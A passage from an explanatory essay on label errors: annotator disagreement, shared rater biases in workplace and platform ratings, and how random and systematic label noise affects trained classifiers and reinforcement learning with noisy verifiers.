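Chew and colleagues first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the one with the most approvals. By this shared standard, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead counted a label as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error by the shared standard, but only 0.68 times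 the odds by the individual one. People seemed to keep to their own interpretations even when the group was split.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators approved more than one label for it, so anyone who stood by a minority label helped make it ambiguous. The analysis also provides little evidence about fatigue or distraction, because its two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label, not two attempts at labeling.

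The main test is based on who approved whose labels. Approval should depend mostly on the item if there is one truth and some items are hard, and mostly on the annotators if people have separate truths. In the second case, certain pairs should also regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning. The variances were 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the particular pair and 0.02 for the person who wrote the label.

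Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes the task better, but their results look more mixed. Under their profile for individual truth, the variances of label writers and pairs should be far larger than the variance of items, but both were smaller. The largest variance was between judges, some of whom were stricter about everybody's work, which is compatible with a single truth. In four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own labels, so part of the pair effect may be people agreeing with themselves. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even a real pair effect could come from a shared shortcut or the same training, and they tested only one task.

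### Two readings of "helpful"

Suppose a developer asks ten annotators to score answers from 1 to 5 for how helpful they are. Six take "helpful" to mean informative and four take it to mean kind. When a user asks about a weak business plan, a blunt answer that lists the plan's faults gets a 5 from the six and a 2 from the four. A warm but vague answer gets a 2 from the six and a 5 from the four. The blunt answer averages 3.8 and the warm one 3.2.

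If the developer meant "informative", there is a shared truth and the four annotators misread the task. Clearer instructions might fix this, but hiring more people from the same pool would not, because the average for the blunt answer would stay near 3.8 instead of approaching 5. If the developer left the meaning open on purpose, all ten answered correctly by their own reading, and the average of 3.8 is a score that nobody gave. The average also depends on who is in the pool. With four annotators who want information and six who want kindness, the warm answer wins by 3.8 to 3.2.

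A suitable average of the two supervisors' ratings could describe the whole job, because they answered the same question from different evidence. Averaging these annotators' scores mixes informativeness and kindness in proportions the developer never chose, because they were answering different questions about the same evidence. A majority vote would drop the smaller group's reading.

For tasks with a shared truth, Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying the instructions and training on a consensus label. Where interpretations really differ, they recommend keeping the spread of labels and modeling how it depends on the rater. In this example, the developer would have to record who gave each score, and preferably ask what that person took "helpful" to mean.

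## Biases that raters share

Supervisors can agree because they share a bias. This agreement raises interrater reliability, so a firm that checks only that measure may trust its ratings more because of the bias.

Suppose two equally large groups of workers do equally good work, and two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.52 within each group. If one supervisor marks the second group down by half a standard deviation and the other does not, the correlation across all workers slips to about 0.50. If both supervisors do it, the correlation rises to about 0.55. In general, let *r* be the correlation within each group, *p* the share of workers in the group that everyone marks down, and *d* the size of the penalty in standard deviations. The penalty adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to what the two sets of ratings have in common and the same amount to their total variance, so the correlation becomes

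*r*′ = (*r* + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²) / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²)

This is higher than *r* unless the supervisors already agree perfectly. If they instead rate everybody too high by the same amount, the correlation does not change. A second opinion from someone with the same bias therefore doesn't help reveal it, and researchers have had to look for other evidence.

### Performance and potential at a retail chain

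One way to check ratings for a shared bias is to compare them with how workers do later. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Once a year, supervisors scored each employee from 1 to 3 on performance in the current job and on "potential", a forecast of what the person could contribute in future, in the same job or a higher one. The firm did not show employees their scores.

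Women were 7.4 percent more likely than men to get the top performance score and 28 percent less likely to get the top potential score. The later *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) reports that women averaged 0.034 points above men on performance and 0.083 points below them on potential. About 16 percent of women, compared with 12 percent of men, received the highest performance score and the lowest potential score.

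Top performers were promoted far less often when their potential was rated low. Among those with the lowest potential score, 8 percent of men and 6 percent of women were promoted in a year, compared with 35 percent of men and 33 percent of women among those with the highest score.

Overall, the annual promotion rate was 12.6 percent for men and 11.0 percent for women. Women's lower potential scores account for 0.9 percentage points of this 1.6-point gap, while their higher performance scores should have narrowed it by about 0.2 points. The summary published with Benson and colleagues' data and code (December 2025) attributes about half of the gap to potential scores. In the 2022 version, the share was 53 percent overall but 33 percent after adjusting for performance scores, age, length of service, race and location.

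To test whether women deserved their lower potential scores, Benson and colleagues compared men and women who had the same performance and potential scores in one year. If potential scores forecast performance equally well for both sexes, the two groups should have performed about equally well the next year. Instead, the women's performance scores were 0.033 points higher, and the 2022 version reports a similar lead among people who had just been promoted. Yet the women's next potential scores were again lower, by 0.048 points. Women were also no more likely to quit. They took about 0.05 more months of leave a year, but Benson and colleagues calculate that it would take about four extra months to explain the gap in potential scores.

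A few outstanding women could raise the average for promoted women even if the firm held women and men to the same standard, so Benson and colleagues also looked at borderline cases. They used periods when the chain was promoting many people with the same job title at other locations, which improved a worker's chances for reasons unrelated to merit. Women promoted only because of this timing later received higher performance ratings than men promoted for the same reason.

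This evidence has a weakness, because supervisors at the same firm also rate later performance. If they rated women's performance generously, women would seem to beat their forecasts. But even if generosity explained women's entire 0.034-point lead, women would still be performing as well as men, and their lower potential scores would still need another justification.

Sales records offer a partial check. Benson and colleagues had sales figures as well as performance and potential scores for 1,062 workers, though the sales and scores usually came from different periods. The women sold more than the men relative to centrally set goals and had higher performance scores, but their potential scores were 0.116 points lower. Women also sold more in the 241 monthly records that include both sales and scores, but the differences in scores are too imprecise to show much. Supervisors may also have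 been judging something that next year's performance cannot capture, such as the chance of becoming chief executive in 20 years, though that would be an odd standard for choosing department managers.

Women's potential ratings were still 0.066 points lower than men's when both had the same manager, so a few prejudiced supervisors did not account for the gap. Female managers also rated women's potential lower. Among workers with the same current scores and the same perceived risk of leaving, women's next potential scores were 0.038 points below men's under female managers and 0.049 points below under male managers. A firm that asked a man and a woman to rate each employee would probably find that both rated women's potential lower.

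Benson and colleagues suggest that retention concerns and stereotyping both contribute to the gap between men's and women's potential scores. Men were more likely than women to leave after the firm passed them over for promotion, and managers gave higher potential scores to people they feared losing. Such a score may be a deliberate attempt to keep someone rather than a mistaken forecast. But the perceived risk of leaving accounts for only 12 to 14 percent of the gap. The evidence for stereotyping is indirect, since it comes from the finding that the gap was wider in counties where fewer managers were women. In an interview with Somers for *Women are less likely than men to be promoted*, Danielle Li said that stereotypes can influence managers when they stop relying on metrics and try to imagine how someone would do in a new role.

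### Gaps with no measure of performance

Most firms have no sales figures for most of their staff. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, analyzed a multinational company's ratings without an objective measure of performance. White women received higher ratings than men, and people of color received lower ratings than White employees. An earlier working paper by Bohnet and colleagues estimated that the company would have had to raise between 22 and 28 percent of Black employees' ratings to close the racial gap in the United States.

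Employees at this company first rated themselves, and managers normally saw those self-ratings before rating them. Women of color gave themselves the lowest ratings. People's judgments tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, so employees who rated themselves modestly might have received lower ratings from their managers as a result. Anchoring would also make two managers who saw the same self-rating give more similar ratings, whether or not the self-rating was accurate.

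One year, a computer fault prevented managers from seeing employees' self-ratings. The managers' ratings then tracked the self-ratings less closely and were lower overall, but the gender and race gaps did not change. Bohnet and colleagues found that managers had anchored on the previous years' ratings. New hires had no previous ratings at the company, and among them, women of color were rated as highly as men and White women. The researchers call the evidence from new hires only suggestive.

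If managers consult old ratings, a bias can outlast the manager who introduced it. Three years of ratings from three managers would also violate the Spearman-Brown formula's assumption of independent errors, because the second and third managers would have partly copied the first.

None of this establishes that the gaps were unfair. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, Iris Bohnet said that the team could not prove bias "because we don't have objective performance information available". Bohnet thought it unlikely that people of color were really performing worse, and told the company that the patterns should give it pause. In the notation used for labels, the average gap between two groups is

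gap in *L* = gap in *T* + gap in *S*

and the company's records contain only the left-hand side. For the same reason, equal ratings would not have cleared the managers. If one group did better work and got the same ratings, there would be a bias and no visible gap. The computer fault removed one possible source of *S* for one year, and even that only partly, since managers could still look up old scores.

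### The same work on a different scale

On some online platforms, customers' ratings directly affect workers' pay. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles, *Nature*, 2025) examines one such platform, which sold home services in the United States and Canada. The platform switched from five stars to thumbs up or thumbs down without telling customers in advance. The data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

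Under the old system, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. Because the platform used ratings to calculate pay, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, both groups got the top rating about 95 percent of the time, and the pay gap closed.

Collecting more ratings would not have removed the 0.07-star gap. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, the average of 2,500 independent ratings has a typical random error of 0.014 stars, so the platform would just become more certain of a difference that might be entirely bias.

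*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* argues that a five-star scale leaves room for subtle bias because a customer can take off a star and still believe the rating is favorable. On the platform studied, around 85 percent of ratings were five stars, so four stars was a poor rating. With only two options, customers have to decide whether the work was good or bad, and few will rate good work as bad.

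The switch by itself cannot confirm this explanation. Someone who would have given four stars will probably give a thumbs up, whether they would have withheld the fifth star out of prejudice or because a shelf was badly fitted. When about 95 percent of all ratings are at the top, there is little room for a gap, whatever its cause. The platform's data do show that the pay gap depended on the scale.

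*How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, an Erb Institute article, describes online experiments in which participants rated white and non-white workers whose performance was equivalent. On a five-star scale, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality, an attitude psychologists call modern racism, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. The attitude affected ratings less when participants chose between thumbs up and thumbs down. Some participants kept the five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those with stronger modern racist beliefs rated non-white workers more favorably than similar participants who did not get this instruction. Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, called this the most interesting finding because the instruction changed how people thought about the rating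 without changing the scale. The study covered only male workers, so the result may not carry over to women.

### When the rating sets someone's pay

Raters can also share a bias toward leniency, which need not involve race or gender. Ratings made for administrative purposes tend to be more lenient than those made for research, but the two kinds usually come from different firms and use different forms, so purpose may not fully explain the difference. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) randomly varied the purpose of the ratings while keeping the work the same.

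The researchers recruited 780 people online to type out text from hard-to-read images. Performance was the percentage of images a worker got right, so the researchers knew *T* exactly. The average was 42.5%. A second group of people acted as supervisors. Each saw a worker's results on only one or four of the ten pages of images, along with the distribution of all workers' performance, and then rated the worker from 0 to 100. The researchers told supervisors that the rating should reflect the worker's percentage across all ten pages.

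In some versions the rating also set a bonus for the worker of up to $2, which cost the supervisor nothing. In some versions supervisors earned less the further their rating was from the truth. These are the results for supervisors who saw one page:

| Rating sets worker's bonus | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Average rating | Share of variance in true performance that ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|
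| No | No | 43.2 | 18.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.5 | 7.5% |
| No | Yes | 42.6 | 12.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 46.7 | 13.4% |

Supervisors were not noticeably lenient when no bonus was at stake. The bonus raised their ratings by about 8 points, even though they were rating strangers they would never meet. Paying supervisors for accuracy removed roughly two-thirds of that increase.

Kusterer and Sliwka start from a model in which the supervisor weighs kindness against accuracy. Let *m* be the supervisor's best estimate of performance, *b* what one more rating point is worth to the worker, *c* how much the supervisor cares about the worker's gain, and *a* how much the supervisor cares about accuracy, including any pay for it. The supervisor chooses the rating *r* that maximizes

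*c b r* − (*a*/2)(*r* − *m*)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *c b* − *a*(*r* − *m*) = 0, so

*r* = *m* + *c b*/*a*

The last term is the supervisor's leniency. If every supervisor were equally lenient, the employer could subtract the leniency, and the ranking of workers would not change. But some supervisors are more generous than others, and the employer can't tell a generous supervisor's average worker from a strict supervisor's good one, so the ratings also become less informative.

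The fall from 18.0 to 7.5 percent fits this account, but the evidence for lost information is weaker than the evidence for leniency. The bonus increased rating errors and led to worse choices in a simulated promotion decision, but both effects were significant only at the 10 percent level. The model also wrongly predicted who would be lenient. Kusterer and Sliwka measured supervisors' generosity by having them divide money between themselves and another worker. The more generous supervisors did not inflate ratings more than the others when bonuses were at stake, and they rated more accurately across the experiment, probably because they put more effort into rating.

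Better information made supervisors' ratings more predictive but hardly less lenient. When ratings set bonuses and supervisors had no reward for accuracy, seeing four pages instead of one raised the share of variance that ratings predicted from 7.5 to 16.8 percent, while the average rating fell only from 51.5 to 50.4. Supervisors who know a worker well can still choose to rate them generously. Supervisors in real firms also have to keep working with the people they rate. In a later part of the experiment, workers who could affect their supervisor's payoff punished low ratings and rewarded high ones.

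### Telling bias from a real difference

These studies differ in how well they could distinguish bias from slightly worse work by the lower-rated group. In the image-typing task, the researchers could check for a real difference because they had the correct answers. In the online experiments on race, they ruled one out by making the performances equivalent. On the home-services platform, the switch to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would have hidden a real difference along with any prejudice. At the retail chain, a real difference should have appeared in the next year's performance ratings or in sales, unless the supervisors who gave those ratings favored women. At the multinational, nobody could have distinguished a real difference from bias.

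The studies that give more certain answers use more artificial work. Typing text from images takes minutes and can be checked against a correct answer, which isn't possible for years of managing a store. Kusterer and Sliwka think leniency could be greater in real jobs, where supervisors have more discretion. The retail study is the strongest of the four on bias in actual careers, because it combines a real setting with evidence from after the rating.

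These findings don't support a standard correction, such as adding a fixed amount to every woman's rating. White women at the multinational received higher ratings than men. At the retail chain, the same supervisors rated women higher than men on one question and lower on another at the same time of year. A model trained on the first score would learn to score women slightly higher than men, and a model trained on the second would learn to score them lower. If the chain added the two scores into a single label, women would average 0.049 points less than men, and the label would no longer show that supervisors had rated women's actual work more highly.

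## How random label errors affect a trained model

Random errors, unlike a shared bias, can cancel out when a model learns from many supervisors' ratings. The remaining harm depends on whether the label is a number or a yes/no verdict, and on which cases the errors affect.

### Ratings on a numerical scale

Suppose applicants who have worked in a warehouse go on to do work that merits a 3.6 on average, and other applicants' work merits a 3.2. Each recorded rating is the merited one plus a random error *R* that averages zero in both groups. If *E*[*L* | *x*] stands for the average label among cases of kind *x*, then

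*E*[*L* | *x*] = *E*[*T* | *x*] + *E*[*R* | *x*] = *E*[*T* | *x*]

so the average ratings are still 3.6 and 3.2. Developers usually train a model that predicts a number by minimizing the squared gap between prediction and label. The prediction with the smallest expected squared gap is the average label for that kind of case. With enough past hires, the model's predictions therefore approach 3.6 and 3.2, just as they would with perfect ratings.

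Random label errors don't change regression slopes on average. A feature's slope is its covariance with the label divided by the feature's own variance, and random error adds nothing to that covariance on average. The correlation does fall, because it also depends on the spread of the labels, which random error widens. If ratings have a reliability of 0.52 and no shared bias, a hiring test that correlates 0.42 with performance will correlate 0.30 with the ratings. Psychologists apply the reverse of this calculation to correct for unreliable ratings.

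Random errors in the ratings mean that the firm needs more data. If the variance of the ratings is set to 1, performance has a variance of 0.52. The test explains a variance of 0.09 in both, leaving 0.91 unexplained in the ratings but only 0.43 in performance. The sampling variance of the slope is proportional to the unexplained variance divided by the number of workers, so the firm needs about 2.1 times as many workers (0.91/0.43) to estimate the slope as precisely as it would with perfect ratings.

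Random error does more lasting damage in a feature than in a label. If the firm used a noisy rating from a previous employer as its only input, the expected slope would be the true slope multiplied by that rating's reliability. A true slope of 0.50 would be estimated at about 0.26, and collecting more data would not correct the estimate.

### Yes/no labels

If the firm records only whether each person was a good or a poor hire, the label errors can't average zero within each group, because a good worker can only be mislabeled as poor and a poor worker only as good. This is a simple example of a 2023 finding by Gruber and others, cited by Chew and colleagues, that training on error-prone labels can cause systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic.

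Let *p* be the true share of good workers among applicants of some kind, and suppose a share *r* of all labels flips at random. The workers whom the records call good are the good ones with correct labels, *p*(1 − *r*), and the poor ones with wrong labels, (1 − *p*)*r*. Together they make up

*r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*

If 20 percent of labels are flipped at random, a true probability of 0.70 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.38. Every probability moves toward one half without crossing it, so a firm that accepts anyone more likely than not to be good makes the same decisions, and the order of the applicants does not change. But the probabilities are wrong. If the firm wanted to skip the interview for anyone with at least a 90 percent chance of being good, it would find nobody, because even an applicant certain to be good would get a probability of 0.80.

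The flips also shrink the difference between any two kinds of applicant by a factor of 1 − 2*r*. The number of cases needed to detect that difference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*r*)², so it takes 2.8 times as many cases when 20 percent of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40 percent are. At 50 percent, the labels contain no information. Above that, they are wrong more often than right, and a model trained on them will rank weaker applicants above stronger ones.

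### When one mistake is more common than the other

Supervisors are unlikely to make both mistakes equally often. Let *a* be the share of good workers marked poor and *b* the share of poor workers marked good. The recorded probability is then

(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

If strict supervisors mark 40 percent of good workers as poor and 5 percent of poor workers as good, an applicant with a 0.70 probability of being a good worker has a 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.435 probability of being labeled good. A model that learns this second probability perfectly will class such applicants as poor, although seven in ten of them would do well.

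Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the true probability at which the recorded one reaches one half:

(1/2 − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In this example the cutoff is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so the firm rejects everyone whose true probability of being a good worker is between 0.50 and 0.82. If supervisors are lenient instead, marking 5 percent of good workers poor and 40 percent of poor workers good, the cutoff falls to about 0.18, and the firm accepts many people who will probably do badly.

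More data doesn't help with either problem, because the model has already learned the recorded probabilities correctly. But as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, the recorded probability still rises with the true one. A firm that hires the 50 applicants with the highest scores will therefore choose the same people as it would with perfect labels, but a firm that hires everyone who scores above 0.5 will not. If the strict supervisors' employer knew both error rates, it could lower its cutoff for the recorded probability from 0.5 to 0.325 and make the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

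### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

| Kind of noise | Chance of a wrong label depends on | What a model can still learn with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing about the case | The order of cases and the right side of one half, if fewer than half the labels are wrong |
| Class-dependent | The true label | The order of cases, if *a* + *b* is less than 1, but with a shifted cutoff |
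| Case-dependent | The features of the case, and perhaps the true label | Neither, in general |

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the uniform model in 1988, and Natarajan and colleagues extended the theory to class-dependent noise. Their guarantees also weaken as error rates rise. For a method that corrects for known error rates *a* and *b* in the two classes, the main term in their bound on the model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*).

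Label noise is case-dependent when the chance of a wrong label varies with the case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes this chance as *ρ*(*x*), where *x* is the case. The paper notes that most methods for noisy labels assume class-dependent noise, but that the noise in preference labels is typically case-dependent because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests.

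Label noise that varies from case to case can change how groups of applicants rank. In one hypothetical group, 80 percent would do well, but the job is hard to judge and 40 percent of labels flip. In another, 70 percent would do well and only 5 percent of labels flip. The probability of a good recorded label is 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.56 for the first group and 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.68 for the second, so the weaker group ranks higher. Both probabilities are still above one half, so a decision based on that cutoff would not change. Noise cannot move a group across the cutoff if good and poor workers in that group have equal error rates below 50 percent, but it can if those rates differ.

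*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) concludes that the harm from label errors depends on how they are distributed over the features, using cancer diagnosis from biomarkers as its example. According to *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023), no method can reduce the worst-case error below a floor proportional to the noise level, however much data it has.

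*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024) proves that under case-dependent noise, no method does much better in the worst case than training as if the labels were clean. The model may still be poor, since this result is compatible with the error floor.

### Networks that memorize wrong labels

These formulas describe averages over many cases of the same kind. In practice, almost every application form is different, so the firm has only one label per form and cannot average several. A simple model has to treat similar forms alike, so it still partly averages their labels. A large neural network can fit each label separately, including the wrong ones.

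Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters still learned to reproduce these labels with 100 percent accuracy. It scored 9.8 percent on new photographs, about what guessing would achieve, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.8 percent. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2 percent of the random labels.

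A firm therefore can't judge its labels by how well a large model fits them. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the random share grew. The networks were memorizing the errors while also learning something from the correct labels.

A year later, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reached a much more optimistic result with a different design. The study kept all the correctly labeled examples and added randomly labeled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it added 100 random labels for every correct one. Only about 11 percent of the labels were then right, compared with 10 percent by chance, yet the best network read 91 percent of new digits correctly. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network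 reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five, another reached 70 percent on ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

The correct label was still the most common one for each kind of image, while the wrong labels were spread over the nine other digits, so their effects roughly canceled out. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. A yes/no label has only one wrong value, so its errors can't spread out.

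The networks also needed a lot of correct data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50, which makes 510,000 examples in total. Rolnick and colleagues note that losing correct examples hurts more than adding wrong ones, which helps explain the steady decline that Zhang and colleagues saw. A firm with a fixed number of past hires is closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested, because each wrong rating replaces a right one. Rolnick and colleagues also let the errors depend on the true digit but never on the image itself, so they did not test case-dependent noise.

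### What newer experiments add

To study how networks can memorize errors and still learn the rule, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. Early in training, the models gave the correct sum even for the examples with wrong answers. Later they learned the wrong answers too, but remained almost perfect on new sums. For the wrong answers they had memorized, the models' internal state one layer before the output still pointed to the correct first digit about half the time, and the wrong digit prevailed only in the final layer. Du and colleagues deliberately chose low error rates and expect performance on new sums to collapse at higher ones.

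In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on data with up to 80 percent wrong labels. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Once networks were large enough to memorize all the errors, making them larger generally improved their answers to new problems. At 80 percent wrong labels, the raw answers were poor, but the networks had learned the rule internally. Liu and Lu got nearly perfect answers by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's weights.

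The researchers knew what to look for because mathematicians had already worked out what a solution to this task looks like. A more general method of separating the useful parts of the network helped less. Nobody has a comparable description of the rule that connects an application form to good work, so a hiring firm could not easily use the first method.

The two studies disagree about which labels a network learns first. Du and colleagues' models learned the general rule before they memorized the wrong labels, which would support the common advice to stop training early. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones, and saw the same order on MNIST. They attribute this to computing each update from the whole dataset at once, which can give wrong labels more influence. Whether stopping early helps may therefore depend on how the network is trained.

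Penalizing memorization can also reduce the harm from wrong labels. In an experiment from *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), 10 percent of ImageNet's training labels were wrong. The penalty made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong labels while still fitting the correct ones, and it improved accuracy on new images.

Language models that have already learned from large amounts of text might be expected to resist a few wrong labels. For *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers further trained three such models to tell positive reviews from negative ones, after flipping some of the training labels. These are the percentages of reviews each model then classified correctly:

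| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

In theory, uniform flips below 50 percent leave the right decision unchanged, so these losses must come from limited data and the training itself. The sharp drop at 40 percent fits the formula, since going from 30 to 40 percent flips quadruples the data needed. Individual figures are less dependable, because Llama-2 did better with 30 percent of labels flipped than with none, which suggests that results vary by a few points between training runs. All three models are also old and small by 2026 standards.

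### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The checker may reject a share *a* of right answers and accept a share *b* of wrong ones, just as a supervisor may misjudge both good and poor workers.

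Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed what happens to *q*, the model's probability of giving a wrong answer. Their equation for its change over time is

d*q*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *q*²(1 − *q*)², where *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model gives both correct and wrong answers, everything multiplying *J* on the right-hand side is negative, so the sign of *J* decides the direction of learning. Wrong answers take over if *J* is negative and die out if it is positive, in which case errors in checking mostly affect how long that takes. The boundary at *J* = 0 is the same as in Natarajan and colleagues' theory. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of *J*. Because the training lasted only two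 passes through the data, this result supports the predicted direction better than the prediction that noisy and clean rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy.

Errors in real answer keys seem to do more harm than this theory suggests. Earlier studies had reported that models improved almost as much with a completely wrong answer key as with a correct one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked one of those datasets and found that at least 16 percent of the "incorrect" answers were correct. After they removed these, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining wrong answers was 8.5 to 10 percent less accurate than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Smaller amounts of error caused smaller losses, starting at 1.5 percent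 when a tenth of the answers were wrong, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level.

They also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

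The two results are compatible because the errors are of different kinds. Rad and colleagues assume that the checker errs at random, independently on each answer, so the errors average out over many attempts at the same problem. A wrong answer key fails every right answer to its problem on every attempt, so *a* is 1 and *J* equals −*b*. Whenever the model gives the wrong answer in the key, training makes that answer more likely, even if *J* is positive on average over all the problems. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong answers in the key were the same model's earlier mistakes, so the model already tended to give them and was easily rewarded for them. A method designed to correct for random reward errors did not reliably help, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. A personnel file is like the answer key because it holds one fixed rating for each worker, however many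 times the model trains on it.

### The condition behind the reassuring results

All the reassuring results require the errors to be unrelated to the features, given the truth. In symbols,

*P*(*L* | *T*, *x*) = *P*(*L* | *T*)

Among workers who perform equally well, nothing on the application form should help predict whose rating is too high or too low. Uniform and class-dependent noise meet this condition, but case-dependent noise does not. Errors that experimenters create by flipping labels at random always meet it, so the results of those experiments are a poor guide to the effects of human mistakes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label errors but did substantially worse with realistic ones that depended on the text.

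The firm can't tell from its ratings alone whether their errors act like random error, and the answer can change when it gives the model more information. Suppose one branch has an unusually strict supervisor, and nothing on the application form is related to where people live or work. The form then can't be used to predict which applicants will get that supervisor, so the strictness acts like random error. If the firm adds applicants' postcodes to improve its predictions, the model can learn to give lower scores to people who live near that branch.

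## How systematic label errors affect a trained model

Postcodes turn the strict branch supervisor's habits into systematic error, because the average error now differs between applicants whom the model can tell apart. Including the systematic part of the label, *S*, in the earlier calculation gives

*E*[*L* | *x*] = *E*[*T* | *x*] + *E*[*S* | *x*]

The random error again averages out, so with enough data the model learns each kind of applicant's average performance plus the average bias toward that kind. The bias distorts a ranking only when it differs between kinds of applicant.

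Suppose two equally large groups do work that merits a 3.5 on average, but supervisors rate the second group 0.3 points too low. Ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7. With *n* ratings from the second group, the expected squared error in estimating what its work merits is

0.3² + 0.7²/*n*

More data shrinks only the second term. An average of ten ratings will be near 3.2, with a margin of error of about 0.43, which is wide enough to include the true 3.5. With 1,000 ratings the margin is about 0.04, so the firm can be confident in an average that is about 0.3 too low.

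A penalty of 0.3 can have a large effect on who gets interviewed, because predictions vary much less than ratings do. The ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7. If the model's predictions correlate at 0.30 with the ratings within each group, the predictions' standard deviation is only 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the predictions in each group also follow a bell curve and the firm interviews the top tenth of all applicants, the second group would get about 5 percent of the interviews, though it makes up half the applicants and does equally good work.

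### Removing the group field

The firm might respond by deleting the field that records each applicant's group. But other features, such as a first name or a school, may still indicate the group. The model's prediction is then a weighted average of what it would predict for each group, and the weights are the probabilities that the applicant belongs to each. If *m*(*x*) is the rating that applicants with features *x* merit on average, the prediction is

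*m*(*x*) − 0.3 × *P*(second group | *x*)

An applicant whose other features suggest a 90 percent chance of belonging to the second group loses 0.27 points, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.03. The penalty depends on these features rather than the applicant's actual group, so a member of the first group whose features suggest the same 90 percent chance also loses 0.27.

Suppose every applicant falls into one of these two categories. Members of the second group then lose 0.246 points on average and members of the first lose 0.054, so deleting the field narrows the gap from 0.30 to about 0.19. The average loss over all applicants is still 0.15. If nothing on the form indicated group membership, everyone would lose 0.15 and the loss would not affect the ranking.

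In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested the effect of systematic label errors using skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They relabeled a random 25 percent of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained networks to detect disease, and tested them on the original labels. They also measured how easily a network could identify the group, using the AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member. The AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

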